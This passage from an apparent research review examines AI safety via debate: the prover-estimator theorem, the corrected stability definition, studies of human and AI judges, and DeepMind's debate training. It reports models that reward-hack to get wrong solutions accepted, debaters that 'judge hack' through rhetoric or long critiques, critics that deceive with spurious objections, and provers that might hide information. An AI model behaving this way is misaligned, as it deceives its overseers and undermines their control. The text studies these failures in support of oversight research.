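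The estimator may also need far more computing power than the prover, while one standard the sketch suggested was "only slightly more". The theorem's upper limit includes a factor of 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. With three subclaims per level and the other numbers as before, the limit is roughly nine trillion operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case limit, so a trained estimator might need much less. If q stays fixed as questions get longer, the limit meets the sketch's weaker requirement that the estimator need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover.

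The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, and finding the truth would take exponential computing power. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the section of the Alignment Project's call written for complexity theorists, UK AISI says that something this slow is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

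The rules of the game create other weaknesses. Unlike the debaters in the 2018 version, the prover and estimator don't exchange arguments and counterarguments, and a prover might hide information in its choice of subclaims. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, so a developer could not use it to trust any particular verdict.

The result gives the sketch's second key claim better support than it had in May 2025, when Buhl and colleagues could only express optimism about an unpublished protocol. But it has not settled the problem, as Irving acknowledged in 2026. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that break questions into parts. Under the new rules, an obfuscated argument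 no longer wins, but a true argument can also lose if it is unstable.

### The error in the definition of stability

Buhl and colleagues named stability as a requirement in May 2025 but left its evidence box blank. Theorists first had to correct the definition of stability, which had made the main theorem in the first preprint wrong. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found the mistake and joined the paper as authors, and the July 2026 version contains their correction. The new definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability rather than in its probability given the other subclaims.

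Under the new definition, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every ε, the verdict changes with probability at most *ρ*ε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If an answer is true only when twenty subclaims are all true, *ρ* is 20, because a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can add up to a 20% chance of a wrong verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such fragile arguments with a review of many drug trials, two thirds of which found that the drug works. A quarter of the favourable trials would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, and *ρ* is 4.

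The definition allows errors to be correlated, which makes a large difference in this example. Suppose each favourable trial out of 1,000 trials has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 67 of the 667 favourable trials will be wrong, and there is a negligible chance of reaching the 167 needed to remove the majority. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance of a shared flaw that makes a random quarter of the favourable trials wrong. Each trial still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance of losing the majority is now 40%, which is exactly *ρ*ε.

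The corrected theorem therefore needs no separate assumption that the evidence is independent. In its call, UK AISI had treated that assumption as part of the earlier theory and asked researchers how to check it. A developer who uses the new theorem instead has to show that the argument would hold under the worst possible correlation.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers need on the order of *ρ*ᵈ debates before they see a useful training signal. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates if *ρ* is 4, but a million if *ρ* is 10. Picking at random in a tree with ten subclaims at each of six levels would also take a million debates on average to find a single flaw, so with *ρ* at 10, debate would be no more efficient than random picking.

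Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might misunderstand the question at the start, and later evidence would not help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove precise mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help if most questions separate cleanly into these two kinds of claim, which they describe as an optimistic hope.

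The call also includes a first guess at the looser definition of honesty that the sketch calls for. Roughly, a system is honest if no small computation that uses the system itself could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Such a system could give wrong answers, but not knowingly. UK AISI hopes that such a guarantee would need less stability.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the call, proposes making small changes to debates with human participants and measuring how much the outcomes change. The institute knew of no earlier experiment of this kind, and nobody had tried prover-estimator debate with people either. The experiments on judges described below do not measure *ρ*. Researchers can now say precisely what belongs in the sketch's blank box on stability, but they have not supplied it.

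### Debaters who exploit their judges

Researchers have worried about human judges since at least 2019. UK AISI traces its questions on the subject to a paper published that year by Irving and Amanda Askell. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, another 2019 paper, warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, and suggested studying how badly debate fails when judges are imperfect.

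Buhl and colleagues narrowed the question to two measurable quantities: people's systematic errors and the errors of the AI model that would stand in for those people. They did not say how low either quantity would have to be.

The institute's own research has since strengthened the worry. Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that March. Voudouris and two co-authors call this "judge hacking" and argue on theoretical grounds that it could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of different kinds of judge might reduce the risk.

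Debate's efficiency makes biases in human judgment more dangerous. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human oversight by how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex tasks. One or two human answers can therefore decide a debate, and a debater who can choose which question reaches the judge needs to find only one that people reliably get wrong.

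Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric can sway human judges. In debates about four detective stories, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same facts, but the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit.

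The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study had too few participants to establish the effect of any single technique.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the rewrite had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them in the opposite direction. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric chosen because it seemed to work. This makes the experiment more relevant to training, which would also select whatever wins debates.

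Honest debaters can use the same tricks, so the effect does not always favour a lie. But if both sides learn them, developers end up rewarding rhetoric. If only the dishonest side uses them well, the tricks may outweigh the advantage of telling the truth.

### Human and AI judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured that advantage with 507 people and several AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three short turns each. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a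 similar approach for COVID-19 and climate change.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

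The figures for AI models come from tests in which the researchers did not tell the models what to believe. Results were also mixed in tests where the researchers did tell them.

People's accuracy rose by 16 points, from below the 50% expected from guessing to 57.6%. With about 90 judges in this group, that is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger if these judges are combined with those who read a debate and then discussed it, since 61.3% of the combined group were right after the debate. If the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found also applied here, a dishonest debater with better rhetoric would reduce accuracy from 57.6% to 49%, and would win slightly more often than the honest debater.

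A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser, and its accuracy did not improve, with 51.3% right before the conversation and 48.8% after it. But Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the false statement half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) sets a harder test, in which an oversight method must beat an adviser that is free to give its own answer. It reports no known published experiment in which a method with human judges had done so against a modern frontier model. GPT-5.2 had the right answer to 85% of the questions in Carro's experiment before any debate, so anyone who believed it would have done far better than the human judges.

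This comparison assumes that the adviser is honest, but debate is meant for systems that might be dishonest. A fairer test would use an adviser that lies on questions where it expects not to be caught. Forcing the adviser to lie at random is a rough substitute.

The results for AI judges are a problem for the sketch, because the sketch uses an AI model in place of human judges during training. That model would try to predict human verdicts, which is a different task from judging for itself. Even so, a developer could not assume that an AI judge benefits from debate just because people do.

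Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges and found that going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who was right but in the minority gave up that view 26% of the time, while a judge who was wrong and in the minority corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58% to 64%. These results are a reason for caution about the sketch's extra check, which repeats a debate with the same model and works best if the errors are independent.

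### Training with debate

These experiments tested debates between finished models, but the sketch depends on what happens when developers train models to win. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Flash Lite, judged them. In the debate version, the larger model also criticized each solution before the judge decided. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

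Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the model kept most of its gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The stability of the result matters more than the small two-point gain, because a developer working on questions with no known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop at that point.

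The critic caused a different problem at first. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for useful explanation. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Kenton and colleagues also describe parallel work by Wells and others, in which debate training raised accuracy but critics learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

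This is the best evidence so far for the practical side of the sketch, since the debate list included testing whether debate works at all. But a single critique of a mathematics solution is much simpler than a recursive debate and cannot show whether obfuscated arguments would appear. The problems also had answers that a computer could check.

### Whether training has converged

Theorists were working on convergence before the sketch. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and others studied efficient learning algorithms in 2023 for games modelled on debate, with exponentially many strategies. Buhl and colleagues added the more specific worry about local minima and suggested that learning theory might produce evidence against it.

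In its call, the UK AI Security Institute also asked whether theorists could derive a learning rate for debate that guarantees convergence to an honest equilibrium. The *learning rate* sets how much each training step changes a model. Kenton and colleagues had to choose one by practical means. They cut the rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training steady, although this slowed progress.

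The prover-estimator theorem makes the target of training more precise by specifying the equilibrium that training has to reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. If the prover cannot find stable arguments it can defend, its reward falls below a known threshold.

This check works only if the estimator is playing well. The theorem limits a dishonest prover's reward against the best available estimator, but a poorly trained estimator might miss errors that a better one would catch. A lying prover could then earn as much as an honest one, and the developer could not detect the dishonesty from the reward. The developer would therefore need to know that the estimator had not overlooked a much better strategy. Researchers have ideas for such exploration guarantees but no reliable method for large language models.

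Kenton's critic also shows why convergence alone is not reassuring. It converged on a highly rewarded strategy, but that strategy was to write at length, and better exploration would only have led to it sooner. The experiment supports the sketch's warning that exploration helps only when the judge rewards the right things, and it leaves the sketch's first key claim about as weak as it was in 2025.

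### Who took up the problems, and why

No revised sketch appears to have been published, so none of its claims have been formally marked as stronger or weaker in light of these results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect their theorem to the sketch, which they say still "has a lot more holes to fill". But Irving worked on both the theorem and the sketch, and the protocol was under way before the sketch was public, so the protocol is poor evidence that a safety case led anyone to a new problem.

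The clearest example of outside researchers taking up these problems is the work of Carro and colleagues, most of whom are at Argentine institutions. They cite AISI's call and a related post by Irving for the suggestion that groups might judge debates better than individuals, and say that few researchers had tested it. They also present their results as early evidence on four questions about juries that Voudouris and colleagues had raised. They acknowledge a Brazilian research centre and other backers, but not AISI.

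UK AISI's call probably influenced the part of the experiment about groups of judges. The rest might well have happened anyway, since members of the team had published a study of AI debaters in 2025 and took much of their approach from earlier research on judges' beliefs. They mention the sketch only as related work. The questions about groups come from the part of the call that UK AISI traces to the 2019 paper, so a safety case had little to do with them.

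Chen, Li and Xun are a better example of what AISI's alignment team hoped for. These theoretical computer scientists found and fixed a flaw in a precisely stated problem without having to work on the rest of the safety argument. A grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson funded Li, and an American research institute funded Xun. The three do not say what led them to the problem, and the published theorem could have attracted them even if nobody had written a safety case.

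Google DeepMind would almost certainly have run its experiment without the sketch. Kenton had led a large study of debate with weak AI judges in 2024, and reward hacking is a practical problem for any company that trains models with AI judges. Liu and colleagues likewise present their study as a response to earlier calls to test human judgement against adversarial arguments.

Counting citations alone would overstate the influence. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, cites prover-estimator debate but studies when a person should step in to oversee an AI agent. It discusses debate mainly to explain how its own game differs.
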